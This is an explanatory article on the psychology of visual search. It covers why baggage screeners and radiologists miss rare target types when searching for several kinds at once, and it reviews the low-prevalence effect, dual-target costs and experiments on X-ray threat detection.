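# Why Rare Target Types Are Missed When People Search for Several Kinds at Once

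## Searching for several kinds of target at once

An airport baggage screener searches each X-ray image for several kinds of object at once, such as liquids, knives and explosives. Each kind that the searcher must report is called a *target type*. Hadjipanayi, Ludwig and Kent (2023) point out in *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* that bottles of liquid are fairly common at checkpoints and weapons are much rarer. Radiologists also search for common and rare types together, since a doctor who checks a lung scan for pneumonia should also report a tumour if there is one. Most experiments on such tasks find that people miss the rarer types more often, even when half the images contain a target of some type, though a few find no such gap.

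Psychologists study these tasks as *visual search*. *Visual Search* (Wolfe, 2025) defines this as looking for targets in a scene that also contains distractors, which are items the searcher does not want. People cannot fully process a whole scene at once, so they have to attend to some parts before others.

*Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* (Donnelly, Muhl-Richardson and colleagues, 2019) describes the artificial colours of X-ray images at security checkpoints. Organic material, which includes most explosives but also food and clothing, appears orange. Metal appears blue, and anything too dense for X-rays to pass through appears black. Objects show through one another where they overlap, and the colour of the overlap reflects an average of their materials, so an organic object lying across a metal one may appear green, the colour of a third, less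 threatening class. Screeners often take only about six seconds over an image before they clear or reject the tray, and a rejection usually leads to a search by hand. They may also reject a tray without having recognised anything forbidden, because the clutter makes it impossible to be sure.

### A search trial and its four outcomes

Laboratory experiments simplify the task. A *trial* is one search, from the appearance of the display to the answer. In a typical trial from *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), a small cross appears for half a second, followed by twelve black letters. Usually all twelve are Ls, but occasionally one is a T. The letters stay on the screen until the participant presses one key for "present" or another for "absent".

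With several target types, the participant has more to remember. Hadjipanayi and colleagues showed each person three household objects, such as a kettle, a helmet and a radio, and then hundreds of displays of eight objects arranged in a ring. Half of the displays contained exactly one of the three, and the other half contained none. Participants pressed the same "present" key for all three types. In the first experiment, they then had to indicate where the object had been, so that the experimenters could tell whether they had found it or guessed.

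Each trial ends in one of four ways. If the display contains a target, answering "present" is a *hit* and answering "absent" is a *miss*. If it contains no target, answering "present" is a *false alarm* and answering "absent" is a *correct rejection*. The *miss rate* is the share of trials with a target in which the searcher reports none. Because it excludes trials without a target, the miss rate can be high even when almost all answers are correct, if targets are rare. A screener who checks 1,000 trays, two of which contain a knife, and makes only one mistake, overlooking one of the knives, has judged 999 trays correctly but has a miss rate of 50%.

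### Terms for how a search goes wrong

A screener can miss a knife because she cannot tell it from a metal pen, or because she needs more evidence than the image gives before she reports a knife. Signal detection theory, the standard mathematics for yes-or-no judgements, separates these two causes. *Sensitivity*, written d′, is how well a searcher tells targets from non-targets, regardless of how readily she says yes. A trained screener who can distinguish the outline of a folding knife from that of a pen has higher sensitivity than a novice who sees two dark bars. The *criterion*, written c, is how much evidence a searcher requires before reporting a target. Two screeners may think the same dark bar is equally likely to be a blade, but one rejects the tray and the other clears it because she requires more evidence.

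Researchers calculate both quantities from the hit rate and the false-alarm rate:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle. A criterion of zero favours neither answer, and a positive one leans towards "absent". Suppose, with invented figures, that a searcher has 90% hits and 10% false alarms. Her d′ is about 2.6 and her c is 0. If she becomes more reluctant and drops to 70% hits and 2% false alarms, d′ is still about 2.6, but c has risen to about 0.8. Her misses have tripled, and her ability to tell targets from other things has not changed at all. (The formulas assume that the evidence from targets and from non-targets varies equally widely, which experimenters cannot always check.)

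Here, "sensitivity" means d′, as it usually does in psychology. Wolfe (2016) warns in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* that in medicine the word usually means the hit rate.

The *quitting threshold* is the point at which a searcher stops looking and reports that no target is present. Someone who lifts the top few papers in a drawer and decides that their passport must be elsewhere has a low threshold. Searchers who quit early give faster "absent" answers but miss targets they never looked at, and getting better at recognising targets would not prevent those misses.

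*Guidance* steers attention towards items that share features with a target. Someone looking for tilted green arrows in a crowded picture can check the green ones and the tilted ones without inspecting every arrow. A screener's attention should go to dark blue and black regions, which might be weapons, and to orange ones, which might be explosives.

Guidance depends on a *target template*, a remembered description of the target that the searcher compares with each item. A template for a knife might be something long, narrow and dark blue with a point at one end. A template for a plastic explosive would have to be quite different. Holding two templates to search for both types at once often makes the search slower or less accurate, a loss that researchers call the *dual-target cost*.

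### The low-prevalence effect

Searchers miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner cut the share of trials with a target from 50% to 1%, and the miss rate rose from 7% to 30%, according to the summary in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025).

Those observers were not experts, and they were looking for tools in cluttered, noisy images. Radiologists show a similar pattern. In a study described in Wolfe's 2016 review, radiologists read 100 mammograms as a separate set, half of them with cancer. The experimenters also slipped the same 100 cases into a hospital's ordinary work over many months, where only three or four of every 1,000 women screened would be expected to have cancer. There, the miss rate was more than twice as high, at about 30%, and false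 alarms were somewhat lower. A test session differs from ordinary work in other ways too, so rarity may not explain the whole increase in misses, but the direction matches the laboratory results.

A stricter criterion produces fewer false alarms and more misses. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) pooled 62 comparisons, from 29 publications, between a low rate of targets (1 to 30% of trials) and a medium one (40 to 60%). The criterion was stricter at the low rate by 1.8 standard deviations, a very large difference. Sensitivity differed by 0.13, too little to distinguish from zero. The figure of 1.8 is probably too high, because smaller studies reported larger shifts, which may mean that weak results went unpublished. The shift was also larger in experiments that told people after every trial whether they had been right, which screeners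 and radiologists seldom learn.

Most of this evidence concerns the rarity of targets as a whole. Caruso and colleagues included experiments with several target types at different rates only if each type had its own response key. This restriction makes sense because a false alarm on a shared "present" key cannot be assigned to one type, and without false alarms for each type, researchers cannot calculate sensitivity or criterion separately for knives and liquids. However, the restriction means the pooled result cannot show what happens to one rare type among common ones.

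### Overall prevalence and type prevalence

*Overall prevalence* is the share of all trials or cases that contain a target of any type. *Type prevalence* is the share of all trials or cases that contain a target of one given type. The two can differ greatly. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, the psychologist Stephen Mitroff gives the example of mammography, where roughly 0.5 to 1% of routine examinations show a cancer, but any one marker of cancer can be ten times rarer, which would be one examination in 1,000 or 2,000.

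Baggage screeners also search for several kinds of target, but with a higher overall prevalence. Because they must also stop items that are forbidden but not dangerous, they find targets more often than they would if they searched only for guns and bombs. Donnelly and colleagues think that this partly offsets the problem of rare threats. Whether it does depends on whether searchers respond to the overall rate of targets or to the rate of each type. If they respond to the overall rate, finding water bottles regularly should keep them alert to explosives too; otherwise, it will help them find bottles but not explosives.

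Experimenters can separate these possibilities by keeping overall prevalence high, often at 50%, while some types stay rare; one early experiment did so with four types of tool. The design also narrows down the causes. Chan and Chan (2022), in *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search*, list four explanations for the low-prevalence effect:

- searchers demand more evidence before they call an item a target;
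- attention gives rare targets less priority, so that searchers are less likely to select and identify them;
- searchers give up too soon;
- searchers press the "absent" key out of habit.

Quitting too soon, pressing a key out of habit and becoming less alert overall should all make people worse at detecting every type of target. So if people miss the rare type more often than the common one within the same run of trials, these causes are unlikely to explain the difference. Early quitting could still contribute, though, if people look first at whatever resembles the common type and then stop, because they would leave the rare type unexamined more often.

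Anyone who compares such experiments has to check what each author means by "prevalence". Some use it for the overall rate and call the rate of a single type its "frequency". Hadjipanayi and colleagues use it for a type's share of the trials that contain a target. Their first experiment had types at 70, 20 and 10% in that sense. A block of 80 trials held 28 trials with the commonest target, 8 with the middle one, 4 with the rarest and 40 with none, so the type prevalences were 35, 10 and 5% of all trials. The conversion is a single multiplication:

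type prevalence = share of target-present trials × overall prevalence

If half the trials contain a target, a type shown on 70% of target-present trials appears on 35% of all trials. *How did I miss that?* (2017) included a condition in which half the trials contained a target and the targets were split 20 to 80 between two kinds, so the two kinds appeared on 10% and 40% of all trials. Unless they are converted to shares of all trials, similar figures can describe very different tasks. A type that makes up 10% of targets appears once in 20 trials when targets are present on 50% of trials, and once in 500 when they are present on 2%.

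### The overall miss rate

Many tests of searchers yield a single miss rate for all types together. Provided that no case contains more than one target, that number is an average of the miss rates for the separate types, weighted by how common each type is:

overall miss rate = Σ (type prevalence × type miss rate) ÷ overall prevalence

Σ means multiplying the two figures for each type and adding up the results. In an invented example that shows the effect of the weighting, a screener looks at 1,000 trays, 500 of which hold one forbidden item each.

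| Target type | Trays with a target | Type prevalence | Miss rate | Targets missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liquids | 400 | 40% | 5% | 20 |
| Knives | 80 | 8% | 20% | 16 |
| Explosives | 20 | 2% | 50% | 10 |
| All types | 500 | 50% | 9.2% | 46 |

The formula gives an overall miss rate of (0.40 × 0.05 + 0.08 × 0.20 + 0.02 × 0.50) ÷ 0.50 = 0.092. The screener finds more than nine in ten targets overall but misses half of the explosives.

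Suppose now that she misses every explosive. Her total rises from 46 misses to 56, and her overall miss rate from 9.2% to only 11.2%. If she found every explosive instead, the rate would fall to 7.2%, so her performance on explosives can change it by at most four percentage points. A modest lapse on liquids, from 5 to 10% missed, would raise the overall rate to 13.2%. A supervisor who watched only the total would therefore worry more about a screener with that lapse than about one who missed every explosive. A good overall score can hide complete failure on one type, and the rarer the type, the less that failure changes the score.

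Reporting the miss rate for each type solves the problem in principle, but rare types provide few cases to count. In the 400 trials of Hadjipanayi and colleagues' first experiment, the most common target appeared 140 times for each participant and the rarest 20 times. One extra miss changed a participant's miss rate by less than one percentage point for the common target and by five for the rare one. Experimenters can average over thirty-odd participants to get a usable figure for the group, but an airport assessing how well one screener finds explosives has only that screener's few cases.

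## Four types of tool at four different rates

When Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner raised the miss rate from 7 to 30%, they used displays that only loosely imitated an X-rayed bag. Rich, Kunar and colleagues (2008), in *Why do we miss rare targets?*, describe the displays as overlapping, semi-transparent greyscale photographs of objects on a background of visual noise. Searchers had to say whether any object was a tool, and the computer told them after each answer whether they were right.

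Wolfe and colleagues explained the extra misses by a falling quitting threshold. Each time a searcher correctly answers "absent", she gives up slightly sooner on the next display, so she speeds up over a long run of empty displays. When she learns that she has missed a tool, she slows down again. At 50% prevalence, this happens often enough to keep her from searching too quickly. In 1,000 trials, a searcher who misses 7% of 500 tools makes 35 such mistakes. At 1% prevalence there are only ten tools, so a searcher who misses 30% of them makes three. Her miss rate is much higher, but she learns of a miss far less often and has little reason to slow down. Eventually she gives up on a display in less time than it takes, on average, to find a tool. The answer times fit this account, since misses tended to follow a run of quick answers and searchers slowed down after them.

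### A rare tool among common ones

If searchers give up early because they rarely find anything, adding common targets should help. With overall prevalence at 50%, their miss rate for a tool that appears on 1% of trials should be only about 7%. If the miss rate depends instead on how often each type of tool appears, it should stay near 30%.

Wolfe and colleagues included a first test of this in the 2005 paper. They mixed three target types at different rates, with an overall prevalence of 50%. Searchers missed 11% of the most common type, 25% of the middle one and 52% of the rarest. The reported prevalences of the three types are 44, 10 and 1%, which add up to 55% rather than 50%, so at least one figure is probably a misprint, but the order of the types and the size of the gap are still clear. Weighted by those rates, the overall miss rate is about 14%, so a reader who saw only that figure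 would not know that searchers missed about half of the rarest targets.

People missed the rarest type in this mixture more often than they missed tools that appeared on 1% of trials and were the only targets (52% against 30%). They also missed the most common type slightly more often than tools at 50% prevalence. Searching for several types at once could explain both differences, but the figures come from separate experiments, which may have differed in other ways. It is safer to conclude only that frequent targets of other types did not bring the miss rate for the rarest type close to 7%.

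Two years later, the same laboratory tested four target types in *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (Wolfe, Horowitz, Van Wert and colleagues, 2007). Nakashima, Kobayashi and colleagues, who modelled their own study of radiologists on this experiment, describe its design in *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* (2013). The four types appeared on 34%, 10%, 5% and 1% of trials, and the remaining 50% of trials contained no target. Searchers answered only "present" or "absent", without saying which type they had found. They again missed the rare types more often than the frequent ones.

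Godwin, Menneer and colleagues (2010), in *The impact of relative prevalence on dual-target search for threat items*, describe the rates differently. They write that the targets had prevalences of 1, 5, 10, 34 and 50%, which would make five types. Those figures add up to 100%, so if each display held at most one target, "absent" would never have been the right answer. The numbers make sense in Nakashima and colleagues' version, where the four smaller figures are the prevalences of the target types and add up to 50%, and the other 50% is the share of trials without a target. Godwin and colleagues appear to have counted the empty displays as a fifth type. They agree that detection fell as prevalence fell.

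Nakashima and colleagues also point out that the 2007 paper contains no statistical analysis of the difference between the types. This matters most for the rarest type, which appears only ten times in 1,000 trials. A searcher whose true miss rate for it is 30% would miss between one and five of the ten more than nine times out of ten, so her measured rate could easily be 10% or 50% by chance. Averaging over a group of searchers reduces this noise, but without a test a reader cannot tell by how much. People may also miss the rarest type because it happens to be a thin, awkward shape, and experimenters can rule this out only by varying which object is rare. The four-type experiment is therefore better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size. It agrees with the earlier mixture, where the miss rate for the rarest type was more than four times that for the most common.

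### Adding a common target to help a rare one

The 2007 paper also contains an experiment meant to raise the detection of a rare target by adding a frequent one to the search. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (Peltier and Becker, 2017) lists it among seven manipulations tested in the 2007 paper. Others were having two people search together, forcing searchers to answer more slowly, and putting several targets in one display. None of these improved the detection of rare targets. Only inserting bursts of trials with frequent targets and feedback did, and this also increased false alarms.

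A guide from CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, concludes from experiments of this kind that a general reluctance to say "present" cannot be the whole reason searchers miss rare targets. Adding a common target makes them more likely to say "present" overall, yet they still tend to miss the rarer target.

What searchers learn from a common target seems to be specific to that target. Someone who has found her fortieth hammer has good reason to expect another hammer but no new reason to expect a saw. She may then need more evidence to accept a shape as a saw than as a hammer. She may also look first for things that resemble hammers, and reach the saw late or never. Either way, finding hammers keeps her alert but doesn't help her find saws. The failure of the remedy does not show which of the two happens, because in both cases she presses "absent" on a display that contains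 a saw. The failure does count against the idea of a single quitting threshold set by how often she finds any target, since frequent hammers would have raised that threshold and given her more time to find the saws.

### Misses that searchers can correct

Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff, two psychologists at Duke University, suspected that searchers had noticed the tools they failed to report. Someone who presses "absent" on 98 displays out of 100 gets into the habit. When a tool finally appears, she may have started to press "absent" again before she recognises it. In the data, this looks the same as a failure to see the tool. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), they tested the idea by letting people take back their last answer.

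Twenty young adults looked for tools, such as hammers, wrenches and saws, among toys, clothing, birds, and fruit and vegetables. Each display held between 3 and 18 greyscale photographs, partly blurred and turned at random angles, on a white background. Unlike the objects in the 2005 displays, they did not overlap. Fleck and Mitroff asked participants to treat the task somewhat like airport security. They should keep the trials moving, but it was essential not to miss any "dangerous" item. Everyone completed one block of trials with a tool on 50% of displays, one with a tool on 10% and a much longer one with a tool on 2%. They saw a message stating which rate to expect, but received no feedback. Half of them could reverse an answer by pressing the escape key during the next trial.

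| Overall prevalence | Trials | Trials with a tool | Misses, no correction key | Misses with the key, first answer | Misses with the key, after corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 200 | 100 | 10% | 8% | 4% |
| 10% | 200 | 20 | 19% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 1,000 | 20 | 31% | 27% | 10% |

The people without the key showed the usual rise in misses. Those with the key made almost the same mistakes at first, then corrected many of them. In the rarest block, corrections reduced the miss rate from 27% to 10%, so these searchers had noticed well over half of the tools they had just reported as absent. Of all corrections, 94% reversed a miss, which shows that people did not use the key to hedge.

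Answer times in the group without the key supported the same conclusion. On average, people answered 231 milliseconds faster on the display just before a tool they missed than on the display just before a tool they found. After a miss, they answered 161 milliseconds more slowly than before it. Nobody had told them about the mistake, so at least some of them must have noticed it themselves. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that rarity had made people act too fast and had done little harm to their ability to find or recognise a tool.

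The usual calculation of sensitivity and criterion cannot settle whether they were right. The average rates of the group without the key give a d′ of about 3.7 in all three blocks, while c rises from 0.6 to 1.0 to 1.4. A pure change of criterion would produce this pattern, but so would pressing "absent" out of habit, which also increases misses and reduces false alarms. There are also too few false alarms for a precise estimate, since the ten people in that group made about seven in the 50% block and six in the 2% block. The correction key gives better information because it separates people who saw the tool from people who did not.

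The result is less complete than the paper's title suggests. Even after corrections, the miss rate was 10% in the two blocks with rarer tools and 4% in the block with frequent ones. A statistical test found no reliable effect of prevalence, but the group had only ten people, and each saw 20 tools in the rarest block. With a group that small, a test can easily fail to detect a real difference of six percentage points. The correction key clearly removed most of the rise in misses, but these data don't show that it removed all of it.

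Fleck and Mitroff thought hasty presses were unlikely to explain what radiologists miss, because radiologists spend 30 to 90 seconds on an image and read fewer than 100 a day. They expected other causes, and cited a large radiological study that had found no significant effect of prevalence on accuracy. The mammography comparison that Wolfe describes, in which the miss rate more than doubled in ordinary hospital work, fits poorly with that expectation. For baggage screening, where an image gets only a few seconds, Fleck and Mitroff recommended letting screeners correct themselves immediately, for example by running the conveyor belt backwards.

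### Harder searches

If haste causes the misses, slowing people down should prevent them. The Wolfe laboratory had already tried this with more realistic images. In the experiment described in the conference abstract *Errors in Low Prevalence Visual Search*, people looked for guns and knives among up to 18 objects in virtual bags assembled from real X-ray images. They missed 18% of the weapons at 50% prevalence and 40% at 1%. In another condition, the computer issued a "speeding ticket", a warning that appeared whenever someone answered "absent" too quickly compared with their usual time to find a target. The warnings slowed "absent" answers by about 700 milliseconds, but the miss rate stayed high.

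Fleck and Mitroff offered several explanations for this. Searchers who have to watch their own speed are doing a second task, which may cancel out the benefit of the extra time. They might also avoid the warning by waiting before they start to search, and so answer later without searching for longer. Or 700 milliseconds may be too short to overcome a strong habit of pressing "absent". All of these are possible, but the last is hard to reconcile with their own correction data, in which people realised their mistake by the time the next display appeared, half a second after the answer.

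People who search slowly of their own accord do tend to be more accurate. Peltier and Becker gave 141 students a difficult letter search, with a target on 10% of trials. Students who took longer to answer "absent" did much better, with a correlation of 0.79 between that time and accuracy (hits minus false alarms). The correlation cannot show that the extra time caused the better results, but together with the speeding tickets, it suggests that what people do with the time matters more than the delay itself.

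Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe answered the objection more directly in their 2009 paper, *Even in correctable search, some types of rare targets are frequently missed*. They too let searchers correct their answers, but made the search harder, and the misses persisted. Peltier and Becker report that the low-prevalence effect also did not disappear in an earlier experiment of their own, and that Mitroff himself later published evidence of such an effect.

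The difficulty of the search probably explains the disagreement. A hammer on a white background looks like nothing else in the display, so a searcher who glances at it recognises it, though sometimes just after she has responded. In a cluttered X-ray image, she may look straight at part of a knife and decide that it is a pen, and a second chance to press a key will not change that judgement. She may also stop before she reaches the knife, and then she has no reason to correct her answer. False alarms also fit this explanation. They almost never happened in Fleck and Mitroff's task, but people searching X-ray images make a fair number. In the 2007 experiments, false alarms became less common and misses more common as targets became rarer, as would happen if people demanded more evidence before reporting an ambiguous shape.

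Fleck and Mitroff were therefore probably right about easy searches. Rich and colleagues found something similar with very simple displays, where the low-prevalence effect disappeared when people had four answers to choose from. A correction key still seems useful at a checkpoint because it is easy to add and lets screeners report targets they noticed too late, although it doesn't help when they mistake a target for something harmless, such as a knife for a pen.

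### What an overall rate of 50% rules out

Almost all of this argument concerns searches in which targets of every kind are rare. In the mixed experiments, however, half of the displays contain a target, so a searcher has no reason to get into the habit of pressing "absent". Godwin and colleagues call this habit *motor priming*, meaning that a movement becomes easier to make when one has just made it many times. They chose an overall prevalence of 50% for their own experiments so that motor priming would be equally strong in every condition.

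Any remaining habit of pressing "absent" would make searchers miss common tools as well as rare ones, since both types share the "present" key. A 1964 experiment by LaBerge and Tweedy, described by Godwin and colleagues, supports this reasoning. People pressed one button for either of two colours, such as red or blue, and another button for a third colour, such as green. Red and blue together made up half of the trials, so the two buttons were correct equally often, but one of those two colours appeared more often than the other. This difference in frequency still affected how quickly people responded and how often they detected each colour. Experiments in this tradition typically show a single item on each trial, so people can't miss it by ending a search early. Rarity can apparently make a target harder to detect even when the person is already looking at it.

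Hasty presses could still contribute to the gap in a mixed search. If people recognise a rare tool more slowly than a common one, they will more often be about to press "absent" when they recognise it. Some misses of the rare type would then be mistakes the searcher could correct, even with targets on half of the trials. But the slower recognition would be an effect of that type's rarity, not of the habit of answering "absent".

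## Metal weapons and bombs in X-ray images

Searching for several types at once may have caused some of the misses in the mixed tool searches, regardless of how often each type appeared. Godwin (2008), in *The Influence of Real-World Factors on Threat Detection Performance*, criticises the four-type experiment because its control conditions, which used a single type of tool at a rate of 1% or 50%, did not measure this effect. He and his colleagues therefore ran an experiment in which each person searched for two types of threat, both separately and together.

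### The cost of a second target type

Early experiments suggested that searching for several targets at once might not impair performance. In 1963, Neisser, Novick and Lazar found that, after long practice, people could search for ten items as quickly and accurately as for one. But Godwin points out that most of this early work used letters, digits or very simple shapes, and he doubts that the results extend to harder searches.

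In 2004, Tamaryn Menneer, a psychologist at the University of Southampton, and four colleagues used coloured squares to test how searching for two targets at once affects performance. Each participant did three searches, one for each of two colours and one for either colour. The combined search was less accurate and took longer than the two separate searches added together. In 2007, the same group found that some participants stopped looking for one of the two targets when the targets differed only in tilt or were complex shapes of the same colour. When one target was defined by colour and the other by tilt, all but one participant concentrated on the coloured one.

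Searching for two types of target at once also impairs performance more when the types look less alike. Barrett and Zobay (2014), in *Attentional Control via Parallel Target-Templates in Dual-Target Search*, summarise earlier findings that the impairment grows as the targets differ more in a feature such as colour, and as more of the distractors fall between them on that feature. For a baggage screener, this means that the number of kinds of forbidden item matters less than the number of different appearances. Guns and knives have different shapes, but both are metal and appear blue in an X-ray image. Godwin and colleagues cite a 2009 experiment in which people could search for the two as if they were one type. Explosives appear orange, so adding bombs means searching for a second colour.

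In *Search for multiple targets of different colours*, Stroud, Menneer and colleagues (2011) recorded participants' eye movements as they searched displays of abstract shapes modelled on guns and other threats. When the two targets had different colours, participants looked more often at distractors in neither colour than they did when searching for one target. Someone searching for blue and orange objects may therefore also look at green ones.

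In *Search for two categories of target produces fewer fixations to target-color items* (Menneer, Stroud and colleagues, 2012), untrained people each completed 5,376 trials, searching X-ray images for metal weapons, for bombs or for both. Those who searched for both were again slower and less accurate. According to the University of Southampton's *Why our brains make mistakes when looking for weapons in airport X-ray scans* (2015), they looked proportionally less at blue and orange objects and more at irrelevant green ones. Misses were particularly noticeable when objects overlapped, as they do in real bags. Practice improved performance, but people who searched for one type were still faster and more accurate after thousands of trials.

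Menneer (2019) also attributes the dual-target cost to weaker guidance, and suggests that holding two colours in working memory, rather than one, could contribute. Godwin describes two ways that looking at irrelevant objects could lead to a miss. A searcher may use up her time on green objects and reach her quitting threshold before she gets to the bomb. She may also lose track of what she has checked, because people remember only the last few objects they inspected, and so waste more time rechecking some of them.

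Colour may guide search even less in real luggage. Donnelly and colleagues report that people rely less on colour when many objects in the target colour turn out to be harmless. Most blue and orange objects in a suitcase are harmless, so a screener may have to make a deliberate effort to keep using colour, even though it rarely leads her to a weapon.

### Eighteen people and two types of threat

Godwin and colleagues had eighteen students search X-ray images for two types of threat, metal weapons and bombs (improvised explosive devices), one of which appeared more often than the other. The students were aged 19 to 53 and had never worked with such images. The experimenters explained the colour code and showed them twenty examples of each type of threat. The metal weapons came from a stock of 95 gun and 100 knife images, and the bombs from a stock of 69.

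Each display contained 12 objects, scattered over a four-by-four grid. Most were things that people normally pack, such as keys, shoes, sunglasses and toys. Half of the displays contained one threat, and the rest had none. Participants pressed "present" or "absent", with no time limit, and heard a tone if they were wrong.

Everyone attended four sessions of about 45 minutes. Each session had one block of 160 trials with metal weapons as the only targets, one with bombs as the only targets and one with both. In the first two kinds of block, the single target type appeared on 50% of trials. In the combined block, the rates depended on the participant's group:

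| Group (six people each) | Metal weapons | Bombs | No target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metal weapons common | 45% (72 trials) | 5% (8 trials) | 50% (80 trials) |
| Bombs common | 5% (8 trials) | 45% (72 trials) | 50% (80 trials) |
| Equal | 25% (40 trials) | 25% (40 trials) | 50% (80 trials) |

Godwin and colleagues treated the first session as practice and analysed the other three. In those three sessions, each participant in the two unequal groups saw only 24 rare targets, so one extra miss raised their miss rate for that type by about four percentage points. Each group had six people, so the results for rare metal weapons and rare bombs are each based on 144 trials.

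### Lower sensitivity for two types

Participants were slower in the combined search and missed more targets than in either single search. Their average sensitivity (d′) was 1.8 when searching for both types together, compared with 2.4 for metal weapons alone and 2.2 for bombs alone. The difference shrank with practice but remained in the last session. The criterion did not differ reliably between the searches, so people had not simply become more reluctant to press "present".

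Some of this fall in d′ would occur even if people recognised each type as well as before, because someone searching for both can raise a false alarm by mistaking a harmless object for either a weapon or a bomb. If she judged each type as accurately as in the separate searches, her mistakes on the two were independent, and she favoured neither answer in either search, her d′ for the combined search would be about 1.95. Most of the drop to 1.8 could therefore come from combining the false alarms for the two types. The slower responses and the looks at green objects are better evidence that a second type makes the search itself less efficient.

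Godwin and colleagues kept overall prevalence at 50% in every block, so they could not also keep the prevalence of each target type constant. A metal weapon appeared on half the trials when it was the only target type, but on a quarter of them when the equal group searched for both types. If people miss a type more often when it appears less often, some of the apparent dual-target cost is an effect of type prevalence.

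In his thesis, Godwin included all four sessions and compared each type's miss rate in the combined search with its miss rate in the single search. In the equal group, people missed both types more often in the combined search. In the unequal groups, they missed the rare type more often, but he found no reliable increase for the type at 45%. Godwin concluded that a difference in prevalence shifts the extra misses onto the rarer type. The higher miss rates could also come mainly from the fall in type prevalence, which is slight from 50 to 45% and large from 50 to 5%. Telling these explanations apart would require a further block with bombs at 5% and no other targets. The tests also treat the four sessions of six people as 24 independent observations, which makes the differences look more certain than they are.

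### More misses for rare metal weapons, less certainty for bombs

Participants missed metal weapons more often, and took longer to find the ones they reported, when the weapons appeared on 5% of trials than when they appeared on 45%. The 25% group did not differ reliably from either of the other two groups on these measures.

For bombs, neither miss rates nor response times differed significantly between the three prevalence rates. Godwin and colleagues suspected that bombs were too difficult for untrained people, whose results would then vary so much that they could hide a real effect. They therefore combined the two measures, dividing response time by the proportion of correct answers. Suppose, with invented figures, that one group takes 3.0 seconds to find common bombs and gets 80% right, while another takes 3.4 seconds to find rare ones and gets 70% right. Their combined scores are 3.75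 and 4.86. The second group is 13% slower, but its score is 30% worse because the measure includes both the extra time and the extra mistakes. On this measure, rarity had a significant effect for both bombs and metal weapons.

Combining speed and accuracy into one score is reasonable if rarity makes people both slower and less accurate, as earlier studies had suggested. But the researchers did this after the separate tests had failed, and running a second analysis makes it more likely that a significant result will appear by chance. The combined score also does not measure how many more bombs people missed. The experiment is therefore fairly good evidence that people miss metal weapons more often when they are the rare type, and weaker evidence for bombs. The failure to find an effect on the miss rate for bombs is not strong evidence against one either, since each comparison involved only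 six people per group.

The three groups did not differ in their overall error rates, although metal weapons were harder to find at 5% prevalence than at 45%. The overall rate mostly reflected performance on the common type, as in the invented example of the screener who misses every explosive.

In a later experiment in Godwin's thesis, airport screeners also performed worse when targets were rare and when they had to search for two types of target, so experience does not seem to remove either problem.

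### A separate criterion for each type

Godwin and colleagues proposed that a searcher has a separate criterion for each target type, and that the criterion is stricter for the rarer type. In the group that saw metal weapons more often than bombs, a participant might accept a dark blue shape as a gun after a brief look. She would need more evidence, and so more time, to accept an orange block with wires as a bomb. If she reached her quitting threshold first, she would press "absent", possibly while looking at the bomb.

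This explains why people were both slower to find rare metal weapons and more likely to miss them. It also fits the finding that, when a display had no target, people took about as long to answer "absent" in the unequal groups as in the equal one. A general tendency to give up sooner is therefore unlikely to have caused the extra misses.

The idea comes from older experiments in which people responded to single letters. In 1981, Miller and Bauer suggested that frequent targets leave a stronger trace in memory, so people need less evidence to accept them. They and other researchers found that the frequent target's advantage disappeared when the two targets looked alike, presumably because seeing one also strengthened the memory of the other.

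Finding bottles of liquid could either help or harm the search for bombs. In the 2010 paper, Godwin and colleagues warned that screeners who succeed in finding common items such as bottles might miss explosives and guns as a result. In his thesis, Godwin considered the possibility that frequent bottles might make screeners better at noticing bombs, but not guns or knives. Liquids and explosives are both organic and have similar colours in X-ray images. The experiment included no bottles, so it could not test either possibility.

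The experimenters could not measure separate criteria for the two types because participants pressed the same "present" key for both. Godwin explains that if participants had been asked to name the type, they would have made the response for the common type far more often. He wanted to prevent the habit of pressing a key from favouring either type.

The overall criterion was similar in all three groups. This is consistent with people becoming stricter about the rare type and more lenient about the common one, because the two changes could cancel out. But it would also happen if neither criterion changed and people looked first at objects in the colour of the common type. Godwin acknowledged that he could not tell whether participants reached the rare targets later or took longer to recognise them. Researchers later studied this question by recording eye movements.

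### Had they stopped looking for the rare type?

A simpler explanation is that participants stopped looking for the rare type. If only 8 trials in 160 contain a bomb, someone who ignores bombs can still answer 95% of the trials correctly. People had stopped looking for one of two targets in some of the 2007 experiments, so this explanation was plausible.

Godwin and colleagues gave two reasons for rejecting the idea that participants had stopped looking for the rare targets. First, participants found some of them, whereas people who had stopped looking would have missed them all, apart from lucky guesses. Second, and more importantly, there was still a dual-target cost when no target was present, as people took longer to answer "absent" in the combined block than in either single-type block. Someone looking only for metal weapons should clear a safe display as quickly in the combined block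 as in the metals-only block. The researchers found no sign that this slowing depended on the group.

The response times are stronger evidence than the errors, because false alarms were more common in the combined search than in the search for metal weapons alone, but not reliably more common than in the search for bombs alone. All of these figures are averages. They show that the groups as a whole kept looking for both types, but one or two of the six people in a group could have stopped looking for the rare type without changing the average much.

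### Dividing the types among searchers

If a second target type makes a search worse, each screener could search for only one. Stroud and colleagues suggested that two screeners examine every image, each specialising in a different category of threat. Menneer and colleagues recommended either specialists or screeners trained to make two independent searches of the same image.

The evidence for specialists comes from comparing people who search for one type with people who search for two. None of these experiments had two specialists search the same bag and counted the threats that the pair missed. Comparing 2.4 and 2.2 with 1.8 probably overstates the benefit, because a checkpoint has to combine the two specialists' answers. If either specialist can reject a tray, the false alarms of both lead to hand searches.

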